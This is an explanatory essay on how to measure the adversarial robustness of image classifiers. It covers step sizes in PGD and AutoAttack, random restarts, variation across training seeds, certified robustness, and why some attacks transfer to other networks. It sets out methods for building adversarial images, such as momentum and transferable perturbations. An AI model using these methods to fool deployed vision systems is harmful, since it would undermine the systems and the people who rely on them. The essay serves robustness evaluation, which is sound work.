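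A step of 2ε moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to an edge, so an attack with this step tests only the corners of the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein compare it to an "informed random search" and suspect that it works better where a defence has made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent. On such networks, a shorter step follows the misleading gradients more closely.

Auto-PGD is also part of AutoAttack, the package mentioned earlier. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

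- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD aimed in turn at nine wrong classes, using a loss that divides a difference between logits by the spread of the top few. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect this loss.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The feature-scattering network's robust accuracy fell to 36.6%, so even the 57.3% in the table was more than 20 points too high.

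AutoAttack changes the loss and the search method as well as the step size, so these drops don't measure the effect of step size alone. Adapting the step size doesn't help when the loss gives no useful direction. For one CIFAR-10 network, for example, accuracy was 89.5% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the version aimed at specific wrong classes.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is generally stronger. They report that it often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse, and that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD typically comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy from RobustBench's set of attacks. This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because on the ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 30.9% under Auto-PGD and 31.4% under PGD with a fixed step of ε/4. A sensible fixed step is nearly as good on well-behaved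 networks trained against attacks. The large gaps in Croce and Hein's results come mostly from less conventional defences, and nobody knows in advance whether a new defence will show such a gap.

### What evaluators use now

Fixed step sizes are still common. Doldo and colleagues used ε/4, as did *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran PGD with both ε/4 and ε/10, using five starts for each, and kept the result that lowered the margin most. It tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier added on top. Its main budget limited the overall length of the change rather than the change to each pixel.

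They also varied the number of steps. On ViT-B/16, a widely used network, 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly were still classified correctly after 10 attack steps, and 8.4% after 200. This share fell by only 2.0 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks. The share after 10 steps gave practically no indication of which networks would have these large drops (rank correlation −0.006). Using two step sizes and several starts can't make up for running too few steps.

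People still run short attacks because they take less computing time. Going from 10 steps to 200 raised the total for all 42 networks from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

Huang and colleagues found a warning sign in the 10-step results that takes less computation than the long attack. For each image, they measured how much further the iterated attack lowered the margin than a single full-size step did, relative to the drop that a linear approximation predicted. Each network's median for this measure had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss of accuracy. If they could run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest medians would identify 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with five if they chose by survival rate.

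Their method checks only the single-step image and the last image of each PGD run, so it can still miss adversarial images produced earlier in a run.

### Do the later steps change anything?

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) report results that seem to contradict the idea that attacks keep oscillating. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, they measured how much the activations (internal values) of a ResNet-18 change between consecutive attack steps on CIFAR-10. They found that after a few iterations both activations and gradients become very similar from one step to the next, and concluded that recomputing them every time is wasteful.

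Their figures support this for activations. In the network with ordinary training, the first measured change was as high as 46.7% in one layer, while the tenth was at most 9.8% in any layer. In an adversarially trained network, the largest change fell from 9.1% to 0.9%.

But the changes level off above zero. In most layers they stop falling after about the fifth measurement, and some rise slightly. If the attack had settled on a peak, the changes would be close to zero. Some pixels jumping back and forth by a fixed amount would produce a small, steady change, though pixels still moving towards the edge could also contribute.

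The gradient figures fit the claim less well. At the tenth measurement in the ordinary network, the gradient still changed by more than 40% in 11 of 18 layers. In the layer with the largest change, it changed by 73.6%, up from 63.9% at the third measurement. If the gradient's length stays the same, a 73.6% change means its direction turned by more than 40 degrees. The gradients settled much more in the adversarially trained network, where the tenth change was at most 20.1%.

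The activation results and the oscillation results describe different quantities. A relative change in activations measures how far the network's internal values moved compared with their size. When the image is close to the boundary, a tiny movement can change the label. In the one-pixel example, if the pixel's original value is 0.5, each jump between 0.01 and 0.02 changes the pixel by about 2% but changes the label every time.

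Hou and colleagues write that simply cutting the number of iterations weakens an attack substantially, which suggests that the later steps do affect the outcome. Their method keeps all the steps but reuses a layer's previous output when its input has changed by less than a threshold.

They also trained networks with this attack, which needs less computation than the full one. With a threshold of 2.5%, the trained network's robust accuracy was 48.78%, almost the same as the 48.75% from training with the full attack. With a threshold of 5%, it fell to 37.59%. This suggests that ignoring the smallest changes made little difference, but that changes of a few per cent were still useful to the attack.

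### Finding out whether the step is too long

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a badly chosen step:

- Plot the attack's success against the number of iterations. The curve should level off, and if it's still rising, the attack needs more steps. The number required generally grows with the budget and shrinks as the step gets longer.
- Check for the warning sign mentioned earlier, a single-step attack that outperforms the iterated one.
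- Plot the loss at each step for a single image. It should improve for the attacker at most steps. If it doesn't, try a smaller step.

They also advise testing several step sizes and reporting all of them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks generally to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they cite a case that needed a million.

The one-pixel example shows why one check isn't enough. Suppose the attack runs for 10 steps and returns the last image. It fails because 10 is even. It also fails with 20 steps, so it appears to have converged. Comparing it with a single-step attack doesn't reveal the fault either, since FGSM moves the pixel to 0.03, where the label is also correct. A plot of the loss reveals the fault because the loss alternately rises and falls from the second step on. A step size of 0.004 then produces a lasting wrong label.

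A plot of average success can hide the same fault because opposite label changes cancel out, as in the earlier table of five images. So it's worth plotting the loss for several individual images too.

Reducing the step size does not always strengthen an attack. For the feature-scattering network, shortening the step from 2ε to ε/10 raised the measured accuracy from 57.3% to 67.4%, whereas AutoAttack lowered it to 36.6%. Anyone testing an unfamiliar defence should try longer steps as well as shorter ones, and should suspect gradient masking if the longest step gives the lowest accuracy.

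## Repeating the attack from new starting points and on retrained networks

PGD's starting point is random even when the step size is good, so two runs with identical settings can climb to different peaks of the loss, and perhaps only one of those peaks lies beyond the decision boundary. In the one-pixel, three-class example from the first section, an attack started from a uniformly random point within the budget succeeds about 60% of the time.

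### A success probability for each image

Suppose the network and the attack settings stay fixed. Write pᵢ for the probability that a run from a random start ends with a wrong label on image i, and n for the number of images. An image that the network gets wrong even without an attack can simply count as pᵢ = 1. Image i survives one run with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the expected robust accuracy after one run is

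E[A₁] = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Now let the attack make R independent runs on every image and keep any success. Image i survives all of them with probability (1 − pᵢ) multiplied by itself R times:

E[A_R] = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^R

R here is the total number of runs, which is usually what papers mean by "R restarts".

Robust accuracy also varies from one complete attack on the test set to the next. The outcome on each image is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The starting points are independent, so the variances add up, and dividing the count by n divides the variance by n²:

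Var(A₁) = (1/n²) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. The attack succeeds on 1,000 of them in half of all runs, on 4,500 in every run and on the other 4,500 in none. About 5,000 images survive any one run, so the measured accuracy is about 50%. Only the first 1,000 images add variance, so the standard deviation of the accuracy between runs is √(1,000 × 0.25) / 10,000, or 0.16 percentage points. Someone who repeats the attack five times and measures 50.1%, 49.9%, 50.0%, 50.2% and 49.9% may well conclude that the starting point doesn't matter, even though it affects the result for 1,000 images.

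But if an attack counts as successful when any of ten runs succeeds, only about one of the 1,000 uncertain images survives, because the chance that all ten runs fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Accuracy falls to 45.0%, five points below the single-run figure. That figure varies little from run to run because successes and failures nearly balance over 1,000 uncertain images, even though each image has a 50% chance of surviving a run.

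On a test set of n images, the standard deviation between runs is at most 1/(2√n), because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 for any image's success probability p. That limit is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.6 for 1,000, so a small standard deviation is only weak evidence that restarts are useless.

It does contain some information, though, if one converts it properly. The expected drop in accuracy from adding a second run is

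E[A₁] − E[A₂] = (1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n · Var(A₁)

In the example this is 10,000 × 0.0000025 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. Estimating a variance from a few runs is imprecise, so it's easier to compare two runs image by image. The expected drop is half the share of images on which the two runs disagree. Here they would disagree on about 500 images, or 5%.

### When ten runs are too few

The drop from the second run can also be misleadingly small. The table compares the test set above, "coin-toss", with an invented "rare-success" set, also of 10,000 images. In the rare-success set, 5,000 images have p = 0.01, 50 have p = 0 and 4,950 have p = 1.

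| Number of runs | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss: expected accuracy | 50.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Rare-success: expected accuracy | 50.0% | 45.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% |

Both sets start at 50%, and after ten runs they are less than a point apart. By then the attack has found nearly everything that restarts will ever find on the coin-toss set, but only a small part of it on the rare-success set, where the network turns out to have almost no robustness. The spread between runs ranks the two sets wrongly, because it is 0.07 points for the rare-success set, less than half the spread for the coin-toss set.

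If an attack on an image fails ten times in a row, we can rule out with 95% confidence only values of p, the chance that a single run succeeds, above about 0.26. At p = 0.26, the image would still have about a 5% chance of surviving all ten runs. After 1,000 failures in a row, the limit is about 0.003.

If p = 0 for an image, no starting point leads the attack to an adversarial example, so the image will count as robust however many times the attack is restarted, even if one exists. This is the usual situation under severe gradient masking, where changing the loss function or the search method is more useful than repeating the attack.

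### Final losses that hardly vary

Mądry and colleagues are often cited for the view that the starting point matters little. For five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. They did this on a normally trained network and on one trained against attacks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers.

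The runs found different images. The peaks lay about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the loss dipped along the straight line between two of them. The loss therefore had many separate peaks, and their heights were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find much higher ones.

Their own MNIST results nevertheless show that restarts lower accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the network trained against attacks kept 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40 steps and 90.4% under 20 such runs. With 100 steps per run, it kept 91.8% under one run and 89.3% under 20. At both step counts, the extra runs found adversarial examples for at least 250 images on which a single run had failed.

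These findings are compatible because the loss varies continuously, while the label switches at a threshold. With two classes, that threshold is a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose the final losses for one image follow a bell curve with mean 0.68 and standard deviation 0.01. They would look stable in a histogram, yet about 9% of the runs would end above 0.693. A single run would therefore usually fail, but at least one of ten would succeed with a probability of about 63%. If the mean were 0.65 with the same spread, fewer than one run in 100,000 would succeed, and even 1,000 runs would almost certainly all fail.

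The drop in accuracy from restarts depends on how many images have final losses clustered at the boundary. If a network has few such images, restarts lower its accuracy by only a few points, even though they determine whether the attack succeeds on those images. Ten histograms are too few to show how common such images are, no matter how many starts each one includes.

The narrow clusters also depend on the particular network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined defences that add a penalty on the logits during training, for example on the difference between the logits of two images. They concluded that two of the versions that need less computation mainly made the loss harder for an attack to increase and provided no real robustness. Restarts matter most on a loss like this. A typical run gets stuck at a low local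 maximum, but a few starting points lead to a high one, so many images have a small but nonzero p, as in the rare-success set. Mosbach and colleagues warned that conclusions from PGD depend heavily on its settings.

### What restarts did in published evaluations

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) compare the effects of more steps and more starts in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a wide ResNet to resist attacks, first on a large set of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and then for five epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255 and no restarts, the network's accuracy was 57.4% with 20 steps and 57.2% with 100.

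This attack had converged in the sense that doubling the number of steps no longer changed the result. Marius Mosbach then independently tested the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and measured 52.9%. When a curve levels off as the number of steps grows, each run has reached its peak, but another run might still reach a higher one.

The drop of 4.3 points is approximate because Mosbach's test used 1,000 images, while the other figures come from the full test set of 10,000. If the 1,000 images were a random sample, their accuracy after a single run was probably between about 54% and 60%, so the restarts themselves probably lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points. The small sample is understandable, since 1,000 runs of 100 steps take 100,000 gradient computations per image.

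Hendrycks and colleagues note that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the 45.8% accuracy of a network trained against attacks without the extra photographs. But they measured the 45.8% with the weaker 20-step attack, and that network would probably also lose accuracy under 1,000 restarts, so the comparison, if anything, understates the benefit of their method. They add that evaluations at the time normally used many steps but not multiple restarts.

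Ten restarts usually change much less. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced SPROUT in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*. This training method adjusts the training labels, adds noise and blends pairs of images instead of generating attacks. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that adds a penalty tied to the predictions on clean images. The table gives robust accuracy (%) at ε = 0.03 for two network designs.

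| Network and training | 100 steps, one start | 200 steps, one start | 100 steps, ten starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 36.29 | 36.01 | 36.8 |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 38.21 | 37.95 | 37.94 |
| VGG-16, SPROUT | 58.93 | 57.9 | 58.08 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 45.32 | 45.02 | 44.98 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 56.13 | 55.96 | 56.01 |
| Wide ResNet, SPROUT | 64.58 | 64.30 | 64.32 |

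In five of the six rows, ten starts lower accuracy by 0.12 to 0.85 points. Doubling the number of steps to 200 takes a fifth of the computation, yet it gives lower accuracy than ten starts in four rows and is at most 0.04 points behind in the other two. On these networks, a moderate amount of extra computing time was better spent on longer runs than on more starts.

The top row is odd because accuracy rises by half a point when the attack gets ten attempts instead of one. If a success on any attempt counts, extra attempts can't raise the expected accuracy. Separate random starts could produce a tiny rise by luck, but 51 more correctly classified images out of 10,000 is far more than chance allows. Cheng and colleagues may have averaged the ten runs or tested different images, or the table may contain an error. If they averaged, the last column measures the same quantity as the first and can't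 be used to judge how much restarts help the attack.

These results are consistent with the larger drop on the pre-trained network, which came from 1,000 restarts. For an image with p = 0.002, ten runs have a 2% chance of finding an adversarial example, and 1,000 runs have an 86% chance. A network can therefore have many such images and still show only a small drop after ten restarts.

### Comparisons between networks

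Most evaluations compare networks, so it matters whether restarts lower every accuracy by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) checked this for its own results. In a transformer network, attention assigns weights that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the others. Differential attention calculates two sets of these weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other to remove irrelevant detail. The paper argues that this subtraction can also make a network more sensitive to small changes in the image, and it reports higher attack success rates on several networks that use differential attention.

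Their main figures were averages over several PGD runs. In an appendix, they repeated the attacks with three random starts for each input on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO (a set of images of everyday scenes). Success rates rose, and the networks with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as those without it.

The rise comes largely from the change in counting. Averaging over runs estimates the mean of pᵢ, while counting an image as broken if any of three runs succeeds estimates the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)³, which is always at least as high. The unchanged order is more informative because the formulas don't guarantee it. Suppose network A has p = 0 on half of its images and p = 1 on the rest, while network B has p = 0 on 45% of its images, p = 0.5 on 20% and p = 1 on 35%. With one run, B has the higher robust accuracy, at 55% against 50%. With three runs, B drops to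 47.5% and A stays at 50%.

Such a test may erase small gaps in success rate but usually not large ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which was not part of the restart experiment, Takahashi and colleagues report success rates of 38.66% with differential attention and 38.57% with standard attention at ε = 2/255. At 4/255, standard attention had the higher rate, 64.90% against 63.18%. The 0.09-point gap at 2/255 could easily change sign with a few restarts, whereas the gap at 1/255 was about five points.

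Huang and colleagues also varied the number of restarts in their comparison of 42 pretrained networks. Their warning sign, how much more an iterated attack reduces the margin than a single step does, still predicted which networks would do badly under longer attacks. This is encouraging for anyone who can run only one start per image in a first round of tests.

### Changing the network instead of the start

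Retraining a network gives it new weights, even with the same design and data, because the initial weights and the order of the training images are usually random. This changes the gradients, and so pᵢ for every image. An image that no starting point can turn adversarial on one copy of a network may become adversarial in every run on another.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, studied how training affects which attacks are easy. They tested two attacks on MNIST: plain FGSM and the targeted attack from the first section, which makes large changes to a limited number of pixels, here up to 15%. Neither is PGD, so we can learn little about random starts from the results, but both attacks depend on gradients and should react to a change of weights in similar ways.

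Success depended strongly on the pair of digits, even on a single network. The targeted attack turned a 1 into an 8 in 97.0% of cases and a 1 into a 0 in 0.1%. It turned a 9 into a 7 in 94.4% of cases, but a 7 into a 9 in only 20.8%. Wei and colleagues then changed the training and checked whether the same digits remained easy:

- After 10 epochs of training, 1 and 9 were the easiest digits to attack, and 2, 3 and 8 were the easiest targets to reach.
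- After 30 epochs, 1 and 6 were the easiest to attack, and the easiest targets were 2, 4 and 5.
- With half as many features in the network's first four layers, 1 was the easiest to attack and 2 and 3 were the easiest targets. With twice as many, the easiest to attack were 1 and 9 and the easiest targets 2 and 8.

The length of training had a much larger effect than the number of features. The digit 1 was vulnerable throughout, so some of the pattern seems to come from the images rather than the particular weights.

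Wei and colleagues also compared networks built with four software frameworks. FGSM was more successful on the TensorFlow and Theano networks than on the Caffe and Torch ones, and the three most vulnerable digits in Caffe were very different from those in Torch. They attribute such differences to both the structure of the networks and the computing libraries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

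A more basic problem is that Wei and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so each setting has only one network. If two networks with identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that fix all of a program's random choices) would also disagree about the easiest digits, then some or all of the differences above are due to chance. Training with several seeds per setting would test this.

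### Certificates across ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test images. They measured certified robustness rather than attack success. For each of 100 test images, they tried to prove that no change within a budget ε could alter the network's label. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeded.

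| Budget ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The accuracy of the same ten networks on unaltered images had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At the middle budget, the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart in certified robustness, so networks with nearly equal accuracy on unaltered images can differ widely in how robust they can be proven to be.

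It would be wrong to read this as a spread of 28.9 points in attack success. An attack searches for one adversarial example. If it finds one, the image is certainly not robust, and if it fails, the question remains open. A verifier works from the other side. The one that Le and Cao used, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on how far the logits can move anywhere in the budget, and divides the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose. If it finishes with a proof, the image is certainly robust at that budget. If it runs out of time, which happened here after five minutes per image, the question again remains open. For any network, then,

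certified share ≤ truly robust share ≤ share that survives an attack

A seed with a low certified share may have produced a network with many adversarial examples, or one that has few but whose logits are hard to bound in five minutes. Both cases would look the same in the table, but PGD would give very different results on the two networks.

The size of the spread also depends on the choice of budget. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε. At that rate, a spread of 28.9 points across ten networks corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the budget a network can tolerate, or about a seventh of 0.007. The same spread looks less alarming when expressed as a difference in tolerance than as a difference in robustness. Similarly, when networks are attacked at a budget where robust accuracy is falling steeply, slightly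 different networks will get very different scores.

Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that does well on some images does well on others. They split the 100 images in half and compared the number of proofs in each half. On MNIST the correlation across seeds was at least 96%, so the differences came from the networks rather than the choice of images. They contrast this with a 2023 study of ordinary accuracy by Jordan, in which a seed's advantage on one test set barely carried over to another (a correlation of 3.1%). On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with or without frost, the correlation for certified robustness fell as low as 31%.

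Le and Cao conclude that many published gains in certified robustness are unconvincing. They list 11 papers that report improvements of 2.04 to 9.85 points without confidence intervals. All of these improvements are smaller than the largest standard deviations they measured, 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on the Mars images. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison is a bit unfair. The 11.8 comes from one of six budgets. At the other five, the standard deviation was at most 6.3 points, and five of the 11 improvements are larger than that. Le and Cao also trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas papers in this field often use training methods meant to make proofs easier, which could produce a smaller spread.

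The networks may have differed in more than their seeds. Training stopped at a fixed accuracy, so some may have trained for longer than others, and training length made the most difference in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

### Measuring attack success across seeds

None of these experiments runs the same iterated attack on several retrained copies of one network, so they don't directly measure how much the attack's success varies between copies. This makes ordinary results harder to interpret. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether their method worked only because the extra photographs included objects that also appear in CIFAR-10. They trained one network with the photographs of those objects and one without, and robust accuracy was only 1.04 points lower without them. With one network of each kind, we can't tell whether the photographs or the seeds caused that difference,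 or whether the seeds hid a larger effect.

The earlier formulas help to plan the missing experiment. Suppose someone trains several copies with different seeds and attacks each one from random starts. The variance of the measured accuracies then has two parts:

total variance = variance of the expected accuracy across seeds + average variance between runs on one network

The variance in a single run's accuracy due to the starting points is at most 1/(4n), where n is the number of test images. With 10,000 images, the starting points therefore give the difference between two single-run accuracies a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, so a two-point gap between seeds would almost certainly come from the networks. With 100 images, that standard deviation can be as high as 7 points, and the starting points alone could produce a 10-point gap.

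Retraining only the last layer would not be an adequate substitute for full retraining. Huang and colleagues trained only the linear classifiers on top of their frozen networks. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy on fixed inputs is a convex problem, so different seeds can't lead to separate local minima, and repeated training should give nearly the same classifier. Most of the gradient that PGD follows also comes from the frozen layers. A stable ranking under that kind of retraining would be reassuring about the classifier, but it wouldn't show how much a fully retrained network would change.

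Accuracy alone can also hide differences between retrained copies of a network. Two copies could each classify 50% of the images correctly under attack, but with only 30% of the images correct on both, so the outcome for 40% of the images would depend on which copy was attacked. It is more useful to compare the share of images whose outcomes differ between copies trained from different seeds with the share whose outcomes differ between two runs on the same copy. This takes only two attacks per copy and would show whether an image survived because of the network's weights or because of the attack's starting point.

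## More iterations, less success on another network

Networks trained from different seeds have different gradients, and networks of different designs usually differ even more. A transfer attack has to work despite these differences. More iterations nearly always help on the network whose gradients the attack uses, here called the source, but they can make the altered image less effective on other networks.

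In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that I-FGSM's success on networks other than the one attacked gradually fell as the number of iterations rose. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that their networks classified correctly, attacked Inception-v3 using 1 to 10 iterations with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, and tested the resulting images on Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152.

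They plotted the whole range as curves, and one of their tables gives its two ends. Their step size was ε/T, where T is the number of iterations, so I-FGSM with one iteration is FGSM. The table shows success rates (%) for images computed on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
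| I-FGSM, 10 iterations | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Momentum, 10 iterations | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Iterating doesn't always reduce success on another network. Dong and colleagues used each of the four networks as the source in turn, which gives 12 source-target pairs. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten pairs and slightly better in the other two, for example 37.8% against 32.6% from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v3.

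### Adding up the gradients

The momentum attack in the last row, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of the gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of that total:

g(0) = 0

g(k+1) = μ · g(k) + ∇J(x(k), y) / ‖∇J(x(k), y)‖₁

x(k+1) = x(k) + α · sign(g(k+1))

Dividing by ‖…‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, gives every step's gradient the same total size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previously accumulated gradient carries over. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and transfer was best near 1.

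"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" describes the momentum attack's success rate on other networks as staying high when the number of iterations increases. The rate must rise at some point, because with one iteration this attack is also FGSM. On Inception-v4, it goes from 28.2% at one iteration to 48.8% at ten.

To explain the difference, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations on Inception-v3, averaged over the 1,000 images. It was higher with momentum, a result they plot as curves without giving numbers. Some of this increase follows from the formula. With μ = 1, the tenth gradient is only one of ten equally sized terms in the total, so it can't change the direction much. The measurement confirms that momentum makes successive perturbations more similar, but it doesn't show that this similarity is what improves transfer.

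### Overfitting to the source

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a model, with the source network as the training data and the other networks as the test data. Networks trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has small regions of wrong labels that the others don't share. I-FGSM follows the source's gradient closely and can move the image into one of these regions. The later steps then raise the loss on the source by exploiting details that don't help fool other networks.

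An invented example with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, with ε = 0.1 and two classes. The two networks have these margins:

- source: 0.08 − u + 5v(u − 0.035)
- other network: 0.13 − u − v

Raising u always lowers both margins. Raising v always lowers the other network's margin, but it lowers the source's margin only while u is below 0.035. Once u exceeds 0.035, the attack has to lower v to make progress on the source.

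| Attack | Final u, v | Margin on source | Margin on other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0125 | −0.07 |
| I-FGSM, 4 iterations | 0.1, 0 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| I-FGSM, 10 iterations | 0.1, −0.02 | −0.0265 | 0.05 |
| Momentum, 4 iterations | 0.1, 0.05 | −0.00375 | −0.02 |
| Momentum, 10 iterations | 0.1, 0.04 | −0.007 | −0.01 |

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and raises both pixels. This fools the other network but not the source. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at each iteration, so it lowers v again when the gradient changes direction, and it fools only the source. With momentum, the total still includes the early gradients when the direction changes, so v falls later and the attack fools both networks. Even with momentum, going from four iterations to ten brings the other network closer to the correct label.

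### Smaller changes to the image

The example also fits another explanation, that larger changes may transfer better. FGSM changes the second pixel by the full 0.1, while I-FGSM barely changes it. Dong and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that steadier directions make the overall change larger.

Their step size of ε/T makes the problem worse, because a pixel changes by the full ε only if all T steps have the same sign. If one step in ten has the opposite sign, the pixel changes by only 0.8ε. More iterations give the sign more chances to flip, so the image may change less.

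*Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison that fits this explanation. On images computed on Inception-v3 with ten iterations, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 27.5% of the time and PGD 18.9%. PGD did worse in all 12 pairs of ordinarily trained networks. If both attacks used a step of ε/10 and no gradient changed sign, I-FGSM would move every pixel by the full ε. PGD would move pixels by three quarters of ε on average, because those that its random start puts on the wrong side could not reach the edge in ten steps.

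Yin and colleagues also extended the range to 20 iterations, again with a step of ε/T. As iterations increased, success on Inception-v4 fell for I-FGSM, the momentum attack and their own attack, which is based on Adam, an optimizer widely used to train networks. Their attack shortens its steps as it goes to avoid oscillating around a loss peak, but its success still fell, so oscillation is unlikely to be the whole cause.

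### Tests of the overfitting account

If iterated attacks transfer poorly because they exploit details specific to the source network, attacking several networks at once should help, because each network's details have less influence on the combined loss. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination and tested the images on a fourth. FGSM fooled the fourth network on 35.9% to 45.7% of images, depending on which network they left out. Ten iterations of I-FGSM raised this to 43.5% to 72.1%. Iterating now improved transfer, even though the step size was still tied to the number of iterations. This is the best evidence in the paper for overfitting, although combining networks may also make the gradient's signs more consistent and so increase the total change to the image.

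This fix does not always work. A further experiment limited the overall length of the change to the image, used six networks together to craft the attack, and tested it on a seventh. When the seventh network had been trained to resist attacks, the iterated attack fooled it less often than the single-step attack in all three cases, for example 19.9% of the time against 32.4%.

Changing the source network gives similar support. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network so that attacks on it would transfer to other networks. Transfer from this network rose clearly with the number of attack steps, though some of that gain was by design, because the training simulated seven-step attacks.

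Other experiments keep the attack the same and ask which sources work best:

- *Going Further* (2023) found that stopping a ResNet-50's training early improved transfer to all ten CIFAR-10 networks it tested and to eight of ten ImageNet networks. The two exceptions were vision transformers, where transfer levelled off instead of falling.
- *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that images computed on networks trained against attacks transferred better than images computed on ordinary networks.
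- *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relation between a source's robustness and transfer among defended CIFAR-10 networks. The correlations for its nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The last result compares defended networks only with each other, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the others. It also uses only ten source networks, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. These studies make it plausible that some source networks have more network-specific details than others, but they don't show that later attack steps exploit those details.

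With a fixed step size, transfer from a single ordinary source rises during a long attack, which is a problem for the overfitting account. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) ran attacks for up to 400 iterations, with steps of 2/255 and ε = 16/255. Between 10 and 100 iterations, the transfer success rate of plain I-FGSM rose in all nine source-target pairs with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 or VGG-16 as the source. From 100 to 400 iterations, it changed by at most two points.

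Dong and colleagues stopped at ten iterations, so this doesn't directly contradict them, but it does show that we can't extend their falling curve to hundreds of iterations. With a fixed step, pixels that changed direction early can still reach the edge later, which again suggests that the size of the change affects transfer. A direct test would rescale the changes from short and long attacks to the same overall size and compare how well the images transfer. If the difference disappeared, overfitting would explain little of it.

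### Sharp peaks

Qin and colleagues attribute the lower success on another network to sharp peaks in the loss. If the source network's loss falls steeply around the adversarial image, a slightly different network may have its peak elsewhere and classify the image correctly. An image on a broad peak is more likely to fool both networks.

Their attack, RAP, looks for broad peaks. Before each step, it finds the small change to the current image that weakens the attack most and computes the gradient at the changed image. The step therefore improves the attack's weakest nearby image instead of the current one. To check the result, they moved finished images in random directions and plotted the loss on the source network. The loss changed less for images made with RAP.

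The table gives success rates (%) from their experiments. MI-TI-DI combines momentum with two methods that vary the image. One shifts it, and the other randomly resizes and pads it.

| Attack | Source and test network | 10 iterations | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted I-FGSM | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 34.6 |
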